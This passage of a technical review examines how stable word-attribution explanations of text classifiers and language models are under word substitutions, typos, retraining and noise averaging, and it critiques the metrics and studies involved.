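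Random noise hardly ever bridges this distance. Suppose someone adds Gaussian noise about $\kappa$ times as long as a $d$-dimensional embedding. The probability that the noisy vector then points more towards a given other token, whose cosine with the original is $a$, is

$$1 - \Phi\left(\frac{1}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{d(1-a)}{2}}\right)$$

For $d = 4096$, $a = 0.34$ and noise as long as the embedding itself, this would be 37 standard deviations. In so many dimensions, random noise is almost perpendicular to the direction from one token to another. In a test on the embeddings of one model, Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion-8B, Jia, Zhang and colleagues had to make the noise about 14 times as long as the embedding before any other token ranked first half the time. Methods that average over moderate embedding noise, such as SmoothGrad, therefore average over distorted versions of the same words.

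Images and text are both discrete, and the relevant difference is the size of the gaps between possible values. A stored image has only 256 brightness levels, but rounding a pixel to the nearest level moves it by at most half a step, or 0.002 of the full range, so an attacker can search among continuous values and round at the end with little loss. Unlike words, brightness levels also lie in order along a line.

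The gaps also vary from word to word, so no single radius suits them all. For Llama 3.1 8B, the cosine similarity to the nearest neighbour is 0.32 for the median token but at least 0.68 for the top 1% of tokens. *The structure of the token space for large language models* (2024) reports that the surroundings of tokens change abruptly across the space. It also reports that the tokens of several models do not form a manifold, which is a space that looks flat close up around every point.

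### Distance tracks meaning

A larger ball would contain other words, but not necessarily ones with similar meanings. In the invented vocabulary, any ball centred on "good" that reaches "great" also contains "bad". Measuring angles instead of distances doesn't help, since the cosine with "good" is 0.99 for "bad" and 0.89 for "great". An explanation required to stay constant throughout such a ball would be the same for "good" and "bad".

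Real embeddings have this problem because models learn them from the contexts in which words appear. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (Diera and Scherp, 2026) gives the example of "happy" and "sad", which both occur with words such as "person", "feeling" and "day". In *A visual observation on the geometry of UMAP projections*, Luisto (2026) compared the cosine similarities of synonym pairs and antonym pairs in older word embeddings, BERT and OpenAI's embedding models, and the two distributions looked much alike.

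The embeddings do contain information that distinguishes synonyms from antonyms, but a ball around a word's vector does not separate them. Luisto trained classifiers to tell the two apart by the difference between the words' vectors. A linear classifier was right about half the time on new words, no better than guessing, while a small neural network was right 64% to 85% of the time, depending on the embeddings. Inside Llama 3.1 8B, Diera and Scherp identified antonym pairs with 91% accuracy and synonym pairs with 72%, averaged over the layers, when choosing among five kinds of pair. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) also found synonymy hard for language models, and treats this as evidence against the idea that the more contexts words share, the more similar their meanings are.

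Developers can train an embedding to put synonyms close together. Chen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models That Walk the Talk*, trained theirs on word pairs at distance $d$ with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \begin{cases}\alpha d & \text{for similar words}\\ \max(0,\, m-d) & \text{for dissimilar words}\end{cases}$$

which pulls similar words together and pushes dissimilar ones at least $m$ apart. They then kept the embedding fixed and trained transformers on it to predict salaries. With eight layers, they could prove for 90% of 50 test sentences that replacing gendered words would not change the prediction, but with ten layers only for 12%. They took the gendered words to be the 50 nearest neighbours of "male" and "female", so the ball contained them by construction. The approach also requires a new model, so it can't make the explanations of an existing one more robust.

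### Every feature keeps its counterpart

Changing the brightness of an image leaves every pixel in place, so the score of pixel 5 before the change corresponds to its score afterwards. Top-$k$ overlap, rank correlation, cosine similarity and Max-Sensitivity all depend on this matching, but inserting, deleting or reordering words in a text breaks it.

When a word is deleted, the measured similarity between the explanations before and after depends on how the words are matched. For example, if the words of "a good film" have scores of $(0.1, 0.8, 0.3)$ and those of "good film" have scores of $(0.8, 0.3)$, comparing them position by position, with a zero added at the end of the shorter text, gives a cosine similarity of 0.44. Matching the words instead, with a zero for the deleted "a", gives 0.99. Atmakuri and colleagues test word deletion and compare explanations by cosine similarity, but do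 not explain how they match the words.

LENS allows for one-pixel shifts in an image attribution by accepting nearby pixels, which is reasonable because neighbouring pixels usually show the same thing. In text, a margin of one word would count the explanation of "not good" as preserved even if all the attribution moved from "not" to "good".

Matching by word also fails when meaning depends on word order. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words, so a comparison that ignores position could find identical explanations for opposite events. Replacing one word with another avoids most of these problems, but the number of tokens may still change, and Mehrpanah and colleagues' bound on attention weights does not cover that case.

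### A gradient leads to the worst nearby input

Atmakuri and colleagues note that when an attack on text follows a gradient, each step usually ends at a point that matches no word. If an attack moves "good" upwards by 0.25 to $(1.0, 0.45)$, the nearest word is still "good", and rounding to it undoes the step. If the attack moves "good" by 0.35 instead, the nearest word is "great", and rounding to it lengthens the move to 0.6.

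The gradient is also a poor guide to the effect of such a jump, because the error of its linear estimate grows roughly with the square of the distance. The error for a jump of 0.6 is therefore about 3,600 times that for a step of 0.01. Attackers can still use the gradient to decide which words to change first. Ivankay and colleagues do this, then try substitutes that a language model proposes.

Trying every combination of word substitutions quickly becomes impossible, because the number of candidate sentences grows exponentially with the number of words an attacker may change (*SAFER*, 2020). Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, counted a median of $10^{31}$ possible versions per film review when every word could change to one of a few similar words. Later researchers found ways to project gradient steps onto real words during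 training, so the 2019 paper overstated the problem when it concluded that adversarial training from computer vision does not extend to text because it relies on gradients.

Images have far more candidates than text, so the number of candidates is not what makes text harder. If each of 154,587 pixel values can move by up to 8 brightness steps in either direction, there are about $10^{190{,}000}$ candidates. Gradients make that search manageable because neighbouring brightness levels have nearly the same effect. Text even has an advantage when few words may change. A 20-word sentence with eight substitutes per word has 596,000 variants with one to three words changed. With enough computing power, someone could compute the explanation for every variant and find the exact worst case, which no image attack can guarantee.

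### A small change should leave the explanation alone

It seems that two images that look the same to a person should have the same explanation. In text, however, a single short word can reverse the meaning. For example, adding "not" to "the film is good" should change both the prediction and the explanation. The definition of a robust explanation allows for this because it applies only when the predicted class stays the same.

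But the explanation sometimes has to change even when the class does not. Atmakuri and colleagues compare "I am happy" with "I am not unhappy". A sentiment classifier labelled both positive, but interpreting the second correctly requires using "not". Integrated Gradients gave that word little weight, which they regard as a fault of the method. They did not report the prediction for "I am unhappy", so it is unclear how much the model relied on "not".

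Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, make the general objection that an attribution may change because the model reasoned differently, in which case the change is correct. Predicting the same class is weak evidence that the model's reasoning stayed the same, since with two classes even a model that reasoned at random would give the same label half the time. Ghorbani and colleagues made a similar point about images, but it matters more for text because replacing a word moves the input much further.

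One response is to test only substitutions that should not affect the model's reasoning. Ding and Koehn replace "the nun bought the son a gift because" with "the woman bought the boy a gift because". The next word is "she" in both cases, and the corresponding nouns should be equally important. They restrict this test to sentences built from templates because such substitutions are hard to find in natural text. Even in a template, a model might treat "nun" and "woman" differently.

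Another response is to take the size of the change into account. Ivánkay (2023), in *Estimating and Improving the Robustness of Attributions in Text*, argues that a definition for text must reflect how noticeable the change is. *DARE* uses the ratio

$$r(s) = \max_{\tilde s}\; \frac{d\big(A(\tilde s), A(s)\big)}{d_s(\tilde s, s)}$$

where $\tilde s$ ranges over allowed variants of the text $s$ with the same predicted class, $d$ is the distance between their explanations, and $d_s$ is the distance between the texts. If the explanation moves by 0.5, the ratio is 50 for a text distance of 0.01 but only 5 for a distance of 0.1. A high ratio means a fragile explanation.

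This definition doesn't need a ball, but it relies on a second model to measure the distance between texts, so it still assumes that texts close together have similar meanings. In one of *DARE*'s examples, a patient's report of "sexual dysfunction" becomes "nerve dysfunction", and the similarity score between the two texts is 0.93. A doctor would consider these different side effects, so an explanation that treated them alike might be wrong.

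### Enclosing the allowed substitutes

A region around the allowed words can replace the ball around the original word. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues start from a list $S$ of permitted substitutes and build the smallest box that contains all their embeddings. Along coordinate $j$, the box runs from

$$\ell_j = \min_{w\in S} e_j(w) \quad\text{to}\quad u_j = \max_{w\in S} e_j(w)$$

If "good" may change only to "great", the box shrinks to the line from $(1.0, 0.2)$ to $(1.0, 0.8)$. This line contains both words but not "bad", even though "bad" is closer to "good" than "great" is. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues calculate the range of possible values at each layer of the network, which gives a bound that covers every combination of substitutes without searching through them. Models trained to keep this bound low classified 75% of film reviews correctly under attack, compared with 8% for models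 trained in the ordinary way.

The bound must also hold at all the points in the box that match no word, and the box can include words that aren't on the list of substitutes. If "fine" had the embedding $(0.5, 0.5)$ and joined the list, the box would run from 0.5 to 1.0 in one direction and from 0.2 to 0.8 in the other. It would then contain "bad", which a competent sentiment classifier labels differently, so nobody could prove that the label stays the same throughout the box. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) found that such bounds are too loose for models not specially trained for them, possibly because substitutes can lie far apart. Embeddings that place synonyms closer together helped, but slightly reduced accuracy.

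Curvature can tighten these bounds. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, limit the first derivatives of a text classifier's output by numbers $M_j$ and the second derivatives by numbers $T_{jk}$. If a substitution changes the embeddings by $\delta$, the output changes by at most

$$\sum_j M_j|\delta_j| + \frac12\sum_{j,k}T_{jk}|\delta_j||\delta_k|$$

Moving from "good" to "great" gives $\delta = (0, 0.6)$. If every $M_j$ is 1 and every $T_{jk}$ is 0.5, the output changes by at most $0.6 + 0.09 = 0.69$. Bouri and colleagues add both sets of limits to the training objective for two older kinds of network, LSTMs and convolutional networks. On one data set, they certified correct predictions for 90.7% of the texts.

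These guarantees cover predictions, but limits on the second derivatives also limit how much the gradient can change. Component $j$ of the gradient can change by at most $\sum_k T_{jk}|\delta_k|$, which is 0.3 in the example. For a model with known limits, this would certify the gradient explanation under real word substitutions. Bouri and colleagues do not derive such a certificate, and one for word scores would also have to account for the change in the embedding itself.

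### What the image results still mean for text

Language models compute with continuous embeddings, so gradients, Hessians and Gaussian averages are well defined for them, and the image theorems remain true when embeddings replace pixels. *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (2025) found that models even assign meaning to points between embeddings that match no word. But the paper stresses that people don't understand language this way, and a reader who asks what would happen if a word were different wants to know about other words, not the points between them.

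The distances that Jia, Zhang and colleagues measured show how much noise the image guarantees would need to cover even one such substitution. For a Llama embedding scaled to length 1, the nearest other token is typically 1.15 away. Noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each coordinate has a length of about $64\sigma$. The table applies three of the image results to the distance of 1.15.

| Image result | Length of noise needed, in embedding lengths |
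|---|---|
| Certificate for a class label, if all 100,000 noisy copies agree | 19 |
| Lipschitz bound on the averaged gradient, before it excludes anything | 29 |
| Certificate for the label of one feature, with a threshold of 0.75 | 109 |

In the Nemotron test, with noise of about 20 embedding lengths, the original token ranked first only a tenth of the time. Enough noise to extend the guarantee to a word's nearest neighbour would therefore usually hide the word. Replacing four words instead of one doubles the distance and the noise required. With less noise, the guarantees still hold but typically cover no other text.

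The theorem that links fragile explanations to curvature also holds for embeddings, but most points on the surface of constant output it describes don't correspond to any text. Replacing an activation with softplus can make the gradient change direction more slowly along that surface without making the explanations of two real sentences more similar.

Results that compare the text with a specific alternative remain more meaningful. The completeness property of Integrated Gradients involves only the text and a baseline, though the baseline must make sense as an input. Occlusion and LIME remove whole words, a change readers can understand, although the shortened text may be unnatural. The test that replaces a model's weights with random numbers needs no nearby inputs, so it applies to text as it does to images.

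## How fragile explanations of text are

Researchers can measure how fragile a text explanation is by changing some of the words, checking that the predicted class stays the same, and comparing the word scores before and after. This doesn't require a region of embedding space. The results depend heavily on the kind of edit, how the comparison matches words, and whether the model's behaviour really stayed the same.

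### The first word-substitution studies

*Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* (Sinha, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tests Integrated Gradients and LIME on film reviews (SST-2 and IMDB) and news (AG News). The search replaces words with near-synonyms, starting with the words that matter most to the prediction, and keeps the version whose explanation differs most from the original. It rejects versions that change the predicted class or that an automatic measure scores as too different in meaning.

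The table gives the average Spearman correlation on SST-2 between Integrated Gradients explanations before and after the changes. DistilBERT is a smaller version of BERT, and the third model is a BERT with adversarial training. The "random" columns use substitutes chosen at random from the permitted ones.

| Words changed | DistilBERT, search | DistilBERT, random | RoBERTa, search | RoBERTa, random | Adversarial BERT, search | Adversarial BERT, random |
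|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| 10–20% | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| 20–30% | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| 30–40% | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| 40–50% | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.36 |

SST-2 sentences average about 19 words, so the first row usually means that a single word changed. For DistilBERT, the search lowered the correlation by 0.35 and random substitutes lowered it by 0.20, so more than half of the drop occurred without a search. On AG News, the search lowered it by 0.19 and random substitutes by 0.14. But on the Flower images, a deliberate attack did far more damage than random noise. Text explanations seem fragile even under fairly ordinary rewording, and a search does only somewhat more damage. However, the random version also replaces the most important words first,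 so it is harsher than an arbitrary edit.

Word substitutions can sharply lower a model's confidence without changing its predicted class. When "a sometimes tedious film" becomes "a occasionally exasperating flick", DistilBERT still predicts "negative", but its confidence falls from 0.98 to 0.57. An explanation that stayed the same would not reflect this drop. On average, four substitutions lowered DistilBERT's confidence on SST-2 from 0.97 to 0.82. RoBERTa's confidence stayed at 0.98, yet its explanations changed nearly as much as DistilBERT's, so falling confidence can't be the only reason explanations change.

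The adversarially trained BERT had the least stable explanations, but Sinha and colleagues did not test an ordinary BERT for comparison. They also counted negative correlations as zero, which raises the averages. For LIME on SST-2, the paper reports identical numbers for the rank correlation and the overlap of the top half of the words, so at least one set must be wrong.

Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, ran a similar search, TextExplanationFooler, on a larger scale. They used five data sets, whose texts averaged from 22 to 919 words, and six kinds of model: a convolutional network, two LSTMs, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. They explained the predictions with the gradient, Integrated Gradients and, where the model had them, attention weights. The search could replace up to 40% of the words but could not insert or delete any, so each word's score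 in the original text could be compared with the score at the same position in the altered text.

In two of the paper's examples, replacing two or three words lowered the Pearson correlation between the explanations before and after to below 0.2, while the model's confidence stayed at 0.97 or higher. Random synonyms changed the explanations less. For Integrated Gradients on an LSTM that classified short film reviews, the area under the correlation curve was 0.01 for substitutions found by the search and 0.14 for random synonyms, compared with about 0.4 for explanations that never changed. The choice of substitute mattered more than the choice of word to replace.

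No architecture was significantly more robust than the others when explained with the gradient or Integrated Gradients. Transformers' attention weights seemed more robust than the other explanations, but they changed more in BERT's later layers than in its early ones.

Some of the substitutes weren't synonyms. In a news text about a visit by Donald Rumsfeld, the search replaced "rumsfeld" with "clinton". The most common replacements included "tar" for "oil" and "humorist" for "comedy". The drop in correlation is therefore an upper estimate of how much the explanations change when the meaning stays the same.

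### Dividing the change by the size of the edit

The ratio that *DARE* uses, attribution distance divided by text distance, comes from an earlier paper by Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues (2022), *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers*. They call it the robustness constant, although a high value means a fragile explanation, and define the two distances as

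$$d = \frac{1-\rho}{2}, \qquad d_s = \frac{1-c}{2}$$

The attribution distance $d$ depends on the Pearson correlation $\rho$ between the word scores. The text distance $d_s$ depends on the cosine similarity $c$ between two vectors that a separate model computes for the whole texts. Both distances range from 0 to 1.

In one example, a classifier labels "press the delete key" as a negative film review. Replacing "press" with "hit" keeps the label and changes the constant's ingredients as follows:

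1. The correlation between the two explanations is −0.05, so the attribution distance is $(1+0.05)/2 = 0.525$.
2. The similarity of the texts, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, is 0.98, so the text distance is about 0.02.
3. The ratio is $0.525/0.02$, or roughly 26. Ivankay and colleagues report 30, which they calculated from unrounded values.

The older search replaced "press" with "newspaper", which makes the sentence nonsense. The correlation was 0.6 and the similarity 0.8, so both distances are 0.2 and the ratio is about 1 (the reported value is 1.1). Dividing by the text distance works as intended here, because a natural substitute gives a much higher ratio than a nonsensical one.

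The division also makes the constant very sensitive to small errors in the text distance. A similarity that rounds to 0.98 can lie between 0.975 and 0.985, which allows ratios from 21 to 35. The constant can also be high when the explanation barely changes. If two texts had a similarity of 0.999 and their explanations a correlation of 0.9, the ratio would be $0.05/0.001 = 50$, higher than for "hit". Readers need both distances to interpret a high constant.

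As an alternative text distance, Ivankay and colleagues use the relative increase in perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. This distance is zero or negative whenever the new text's perplexity is no higher than the old one's, and the ratio then has no useful meaning. The two versions of the constant also have different scales. In Sinha and colleagues' SST-2 experiments, the chosen substitutions raised the average perplexity for DistilBERT from 131 to about 286, a text distance of about 1.2, compared with 0.02 in the "hit" example.

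To estimate the constant, Ivankay and colleagues generated substitutes with a masked language model, which predicts hidden words from their context. They tested the same six kinds of model and five data sets as before. The estimates were usually 30% to 50% higher than with the older search when sentence similarity was in the denominator, and 50% to 150% higher when perplexity was. These are still lower bounds on the true maximum, because the search can miss worse substitutes and because it picks the substitute with the largest attribution distance, which isn't always the one with the largest ratio.

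A substitute that fits its context can still change a text's meaning. In a sports story, the new search replaced "week" with "playoffs" and "streak" with "steelers", the name of a football team. The text similarity was 0.97, the correlation between the explanations was 0.02 and the ratio was 14.9. Both new words are strong evidence for the label "Sports", so a faithful explanation should treat them as important. The older search turned "peek at the week" into "hoodwink at the zou", yet the text similarity was still 0.90.

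### Everyday edits and large language models

These studies used models with at most about 125 million parameters. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, compared two such encoders with four much larger decoders, which labelled texts by prompt. Instead of searching for harmful substitutes, they made random edits of the kind that occur in everyday business texts:

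- swapping neighbouring characters or deleting characters
- replacing words with synonyms, deleting words or shuffling words within a small window
- translating the text into German and back.

Each of the six edits had three settings. For every edit except the translation, the settings changed 5%, 10% or 20% of the characters or words. Applying the edits to 200 texts from each of SST-2, AG News and IMDB gives 64,800 cases across the six models.

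Zhang and colleagues applied leave-one-out occlusion to the probability of the predicted class, because it needs only the model's outputs. Their main measure, the flip rate, is the share of cases where the top-ranked word changes. The table also gives the flip rate for cases where the predicted class stayed the same, and the overlap between the two sets of top five words, which is the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words across both sets.

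| Model | Parameters | SST-2 | AG News | IMDB | Average flip rate | Same class only | Top-5 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 110 million | 0.413 | 0.422 | 0.590 | 0.475 | 0.471 | 0.616 |
| RoBERTa | 125 million | 0.282 | 0.504 | 0.607 | 0.465 | 0.465 | 0.604 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 0.148 | 0.127 | 0.168 | 0.147 | 0.125 | 0.849 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 0.149 | 0.111 | 0.189 | 0.150 | 0.133 | 0.850 |
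| Qwen 2.5 | 14 billion | 0.146 | 0.051 | 0.159 | 0.119 | 0.105 | 0.866 |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 0.102 | 0.031 | 0.115 | 0.083 | 0.075 | 0.894 |

The average flip rate was 0.470 for the encoders and 73% lower, at 0.125, for the decoders. Restricting the comparison to cases with the same predicted class made hardly any difference. An overlap of 0.61 means that about 3.8 of the five top words stayed the same, and 0.87 means about 4.6.

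The gap between encoders and decoders depended strongly on the edit. Deleting words gave flip rates of 0.834 for encoders and 0.198 for decoders, and shuffling gave 0.692 and 0.221. The averages imply rates of about 0.6 and 0.15 for the two kinds of typo. Synonyms and back-translation rarely changed the top word in either group, with rates of 0.027 to 0.030 for encoders and 0.021 to 0.022 for decoders.

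Some of these edits are severe. When 20% of characters change, about two thirds of five-letter words contain at least one changed character. The near-zero rates for back-translation are surprising, since a retranslated text usually has some different words. One possible reason is that many texts came back almost unchanged, in which case the low rate is weak evidence of robustness to paraphrase.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of architecture from that of size, because their smallest decoder has 56 times as many parameters as their largest encoder. Size does seem to matter among the decoders, since the flip rate fell from 0.150 to 0.083 between the two Llama models and from 0.147 to 0.119 between the two Qwen models. The more stable explanations also take more compute. By the paper's figures, given the number of queries occlusion needs, it takes 64 times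 as much compute with the 7–8 billion parameter models as with BERT, and 636 times as much with the largest model.

### Could the way of measuring explain the gap?

The formula for the flip rate compares the position of the top word before and after the edit. Deleting the first word of "a truly wonderful film" moves "wonderful" from position 3 to position 2, so the formula counts a flip even though "wonderful" is still the top word.

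How often this would happen is easy to estimate. Suppose the top word is equally likely to be anywhere in a text of $n$ words, and $m$ random words disappear. The top word keeps its position only if all the deleted words come after it, which has probability

$$\frac{n-m}{n(m+1)}$$

The table applies this to the average text lengths that other studies report for the three data sets.

| Data set | Words | Words deleted at 5%, 10% and 20% | Flip rate if the ranking never changed |
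|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 19 | 0, 1, 3 | 0.44 |
| AG News | 45 | 2, 4, 9 | 0.81 |
| IMDB | 227 | 11, 22, 45 | 0.95 |

The average is 0.73, close to the encoders' 0.834 under word deletion. About 0.10 of this comes from cases where the top word disappears, which any comparison would count as a flip. The remaining 0.63 would come only from the numbering. The numbering could also account for up to a third of the rise in the encoders' flip rate between SST-2 and IMDB, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to how encoders spread importance over long texts.

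However, shifted positions can't explain most of the gap between encoders and decoders. Without word deletion, the average flip rates would still be about 0.40 for encoders and 0.11 for decoders. Typos normally leave words in place, and the shuffling moves at most a fifth of them.

Tied scores are a more serious problem. When several words have the same score, the method picks the leftmost. Suppose a large model gives a long film review a 0.9999 probability of being positive, and the reported probability stays the same whichever word is removed. Every word then scores zero, so the method picks the first word both before and after an edit. The explanation looks perfectly stable but contains no information. If the decoders were otherwise as unstable as the encoders, such ties in 73% of cases would produce the whole gap.

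The decoders' flip rate under word deletion was only 0.198. If the code compares positions, as the formula does, a top word at a random place in the text would flip about 73% of the time, so the low rate would mean that the decoders' top word was usually at or near the start, as it would be with many ties. If the code compares the words themselves, shifted positions don't matter and the low rate may be genuine. The published figures don't show which comparison the code uses. The encoders' low rate under back-translation fits a comparison by position only if most texts kept their length.

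Zhang and colleagues recognised that very confident models could distort the results, which is partly why they checked the cases where the predicted class didn't change. But that check doesn't remove ties, because a very confident model usually keeps its label. They also tried LIME, which was even less stable than occlusion, with flip rates of 0.744 and 0.589 on 180 cases. They tested LIME only for BERT on SST-2, so the result doesn't show that the decoders' explanations would be stable under another method.

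Either reporting the share of ties or scoring words by the change in log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, would settle the question. If removing a word lowers the probability from 0.99999 to 0.9999, the change is only 0.00009, but the log-odds fall by 2.3.

The encoder results are also open to some doubt. RoBERTa's predicted class stayed the same in 100.0% of cases on all three data sets, even with a fifth of the characters changed, while the decoders' classes changed in 1.5% to 4% of cases. The paper does not mention fine-tuning the encoders or give their accuracy. *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (Zafar, Donini and colleagues, 2021) describes a classifier with untrained final layers that gave every IMDB review the same label. If something similar happened here, the encoder explanations would describe models that had not learned the task.

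### Other measurements

In *Investigating the Impact of Model Instability on Explanations and Uncertainty*, an earlier comparison, Marjanović, Augenstein and Lioma (2024) used models of more similar size. They tested three encoders (BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA) and two small decoders (GPT-2 medium and OPT-350M) on sentiment and hate speech. They changed 5% of the words and measured how well four kinds of gradient-based explanation correlated with the originals. Integrated Gradients was the most robust method for the encoders, while other gradient methods did better for the decoders. Neither architecture had a simple advantage, and the ranking of the methods didn't carry over from one model to another.

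Marjanović and colleagues found that synonyms and keyboard typos disturbed the explanations least. Replacing words with a mask token, or letters with similar-looking digits, disturbed them more. This agrees with the low flip rates for synonyms in the 2026 comparison, but in both cases the synonyms may have changed less of the text than the other edits. Marjanović and colleagues found substitutes for only about 16% of the words in one data set, and one was "disingenous" for "artful".

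*Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (2026) tested encoders on paraphrased texts. For BERT, paraphrasing lowered a score of explanation similarity by 10% to 14%, for example from 0.110 to 0.095 on SST-2. The score is calculated separately for the original texts and the paraphrases, so it doesn't show how much any single explanation changed.

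Most recent evidence on large language models measures something other than the distance between two lists of word scores. The closest to that measure is *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026), which compares the feature ranking and the top five features across variants of a prompt. It finds both stable on average, with modest changes under paraphrase. Its method, RISE (unrelated to the image method of the same name), gives up some ranking stability to avoid crediting redundant parts of the prompt.

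*Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) tests methods that identify which turns of a conversation led a language model to respond unsafely. Paraphrasing the user's turns lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 61.9 to 46.9 for finding the right turns, but only from 91.4 to 88.0 for finding the right passages. These scores measure agreement with human labels, so an attribution could change a lot and keep the same score if it stayed equally accurate.

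*Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026) studies graphs that trace how a model's internal features contribute to its output. When one token of the prompt changed, the influence of the features it calls core changed by 40% on average, and that of randomly chosen features by 45%. A small edit can thus considerably alter the model's internal computation. If so, a perfectly stable list of word scores would leave out a real change in that computation.

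None of these four studies of large language models, including the one by Zhang and colleagues, searched for the most harmful substitutions, so their results don't show how fragile the explanations are in the worst case.

### Instability across retrained models

Retraining a model can also change its explanation of the same text. This problem is separate from fragility under edits. No edit can change a linear model's gradient, but a second linear model with the same accuracy may have a different one. A training procedure without randomness always produces the same model, but that model's explanations may still be fragile under edits.

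Zafar and colleagues trained pairs of classifiers that differed only in the random starting weights of their final layers. Across four encoders and four data sets, the two classifiers in each pair agreed on 88% to 98% of their predictions. For texts on which they agreed, Zafar and colleagues compared the quarter of the tokens ranked highest for each classifier. The table gives the overlap, averaged over the 16 combinations of encoder and data set, and the overlap between a trained classifier and one whose final layers were untrained. Two random rankings would have an overlap of about 0.14.

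| Explanation | Two trained classifiers | Trained and untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| SHAP | 0.65 | 0.29 |

An overlap of 0.56 means the two explanations share 72% of their top tokens. Agreement can be much lower for a single text. Both BERT classifiers labelled a sentence about "a deftly wrought suspense yarn" as positive, but their lists of the top six tokens had only "at" and "yarn" in common. One list included "substance" and "coloring", and the other included "heart" and "suspense".

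With the three gradient-based methods, a trained classifier's explanations resembled an untrained classifier's almost as much as they resembled its trained twin's. Part of the reason is that all the classifiers started from the same pretrained encoder. Zafar and colleagues also used the length of the gradient, which ignores its sign. In the earlier ResNet-50 test, maps without signs also changed little after the final layer was randomised. SHAP distinguished the trained classifiers from the untrained ones much better.

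The explanations for two trained classifiers can differ and both be correct. If two words always occur together, one model may rely on the first and the other on the second. Zafar and colleagues suggest this kind of redundancy as a cause of the differences, since several words in a review often support the same label.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turn this observation into a theorem. Suppose that two equally good models rank two correlated features in opposite orders. No ranking of the features can then have all three of these properties:

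- It is faithful, which here means that it agrees with each model's own attributions.
- It is stable, so it stays the same after retraining.
- It is complete, so it puts every pair of features in order.

The proof is that a stable and complete ranking must put one of the two features first for both models, and that order is wrong for one of them. The theorem covers only retraining, and it doesn't rule out explanations of a single model that are both faithful and robust to edits.

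Most of the evidence in *The Attribution Impossibility* comes from tables of numerical data. In one text experiment, Caraker and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT on SST-2 with five random seeds and ranked the tokens by attention. The order was unstable for 14.5% of neighbouring token pairs, including "not" and "bad", although the full rankings correlated at 0.96 on average. They call this result preliminary, partly because attention weights don't meet the assumptions behind their quantitative bounds. They also trained 50 tree-based models on word counts from newsgroup posts, and the top-ranked word was unstable for 60% of the posts.

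Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the attributions of at least 25 retrained models and reporting a tie where the models disagree. Like SmoothGrad, this makes an explanation more stable by averaging, but over models instead of inputs. The average describes the group of models, so a person who wants to know why one particular model rejected their application still needs that model's own explanation.

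## Smoothing explanations of text with noise or masking

Averaging is the easiest image method to try on text because it works on an already trained model. For text, SmoothGrad adds noise to the word embeddings instead of pixel values. The noisy copies are only distorted versions of the same words, but averaging their gradients can still cancel out fluctuations around the original text. Only experiments can show whether this makes an explanation more stable when a real word changes, and most experiments on text measured something else.

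### Embedding noise in translation models

In *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation*, Ding, Xu and Koehn (2019) wanted to know which word of a source sentence led a translation model to each word of the translation. They scored the source words by gradient times input, averaged the scores over 30 noisy copies, and compared the resulting word pairs with pairs that people had marked. The table gives the error rate for German to English, where 0 means perfect agreement. It also includes attention weights, with and without averaging over noisy copies.

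| Model | Attention | Attention, averaged | Gradient times input | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 38.5 | 40.2 | 33.1 | 27.3 |
| LSTM | 42.8 | 47.3 | 47.5 | 31.4 |
| Transformer | 53.4 | 55.8 | 77.7 | 36.4 |

For the transformer, averaging more than halved the error, but the same noise made attention weights slightly worse. Ding and colleagues conclude that the transformer is so non-linear almost everywhere that its gradient at a single point gives little information about the surrounding region. In one example sentence, the plain gradient assigned "wir" almost no importance for the word "we", while SmoothGrad ranked it first.

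Too little noise had little effect on the same sentence, and too much made its word pairs almost random. Ding and colleagues chose the noise level using 30 sentences from the German–English test set, which slightly favours the transformer's result. Smilkov and colleagues recommend the same level for images.

These results don't measure robustness, because nobody edited a sentence and compared the scores before and after. Averaging also spread the transformer's scores over more source words, raising their entropy from 1.91 to 2.76. As with attention maps, near-uniform scores have less room to change, so even a gain in stability might have come only from this spreading.

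### Word swaps in language models

Ding and Koehn did measure robustness two years later, using the template sentences in which "nun" becomes "woman". They tested an LSTM, a 16-layer transformer and a QRNN (a recurrent network with convolutions). They replaced each model's final layer with one that predicts whether the next verb is singular or plural, or whether the next pronoun is masculine or feminine. The swaps leave every other word in place, so the scores can be compared word by word. The table shows the average Pearson correlation between the scores before and after the swap, for cases with the expected answer.

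| Model | Verb: gradient | Verb: SmoothGrad | Verb: Integrated Gradients | Pronoun: gradient | Pronoun: SmoothGrad | Pronoun: Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| QRNN | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
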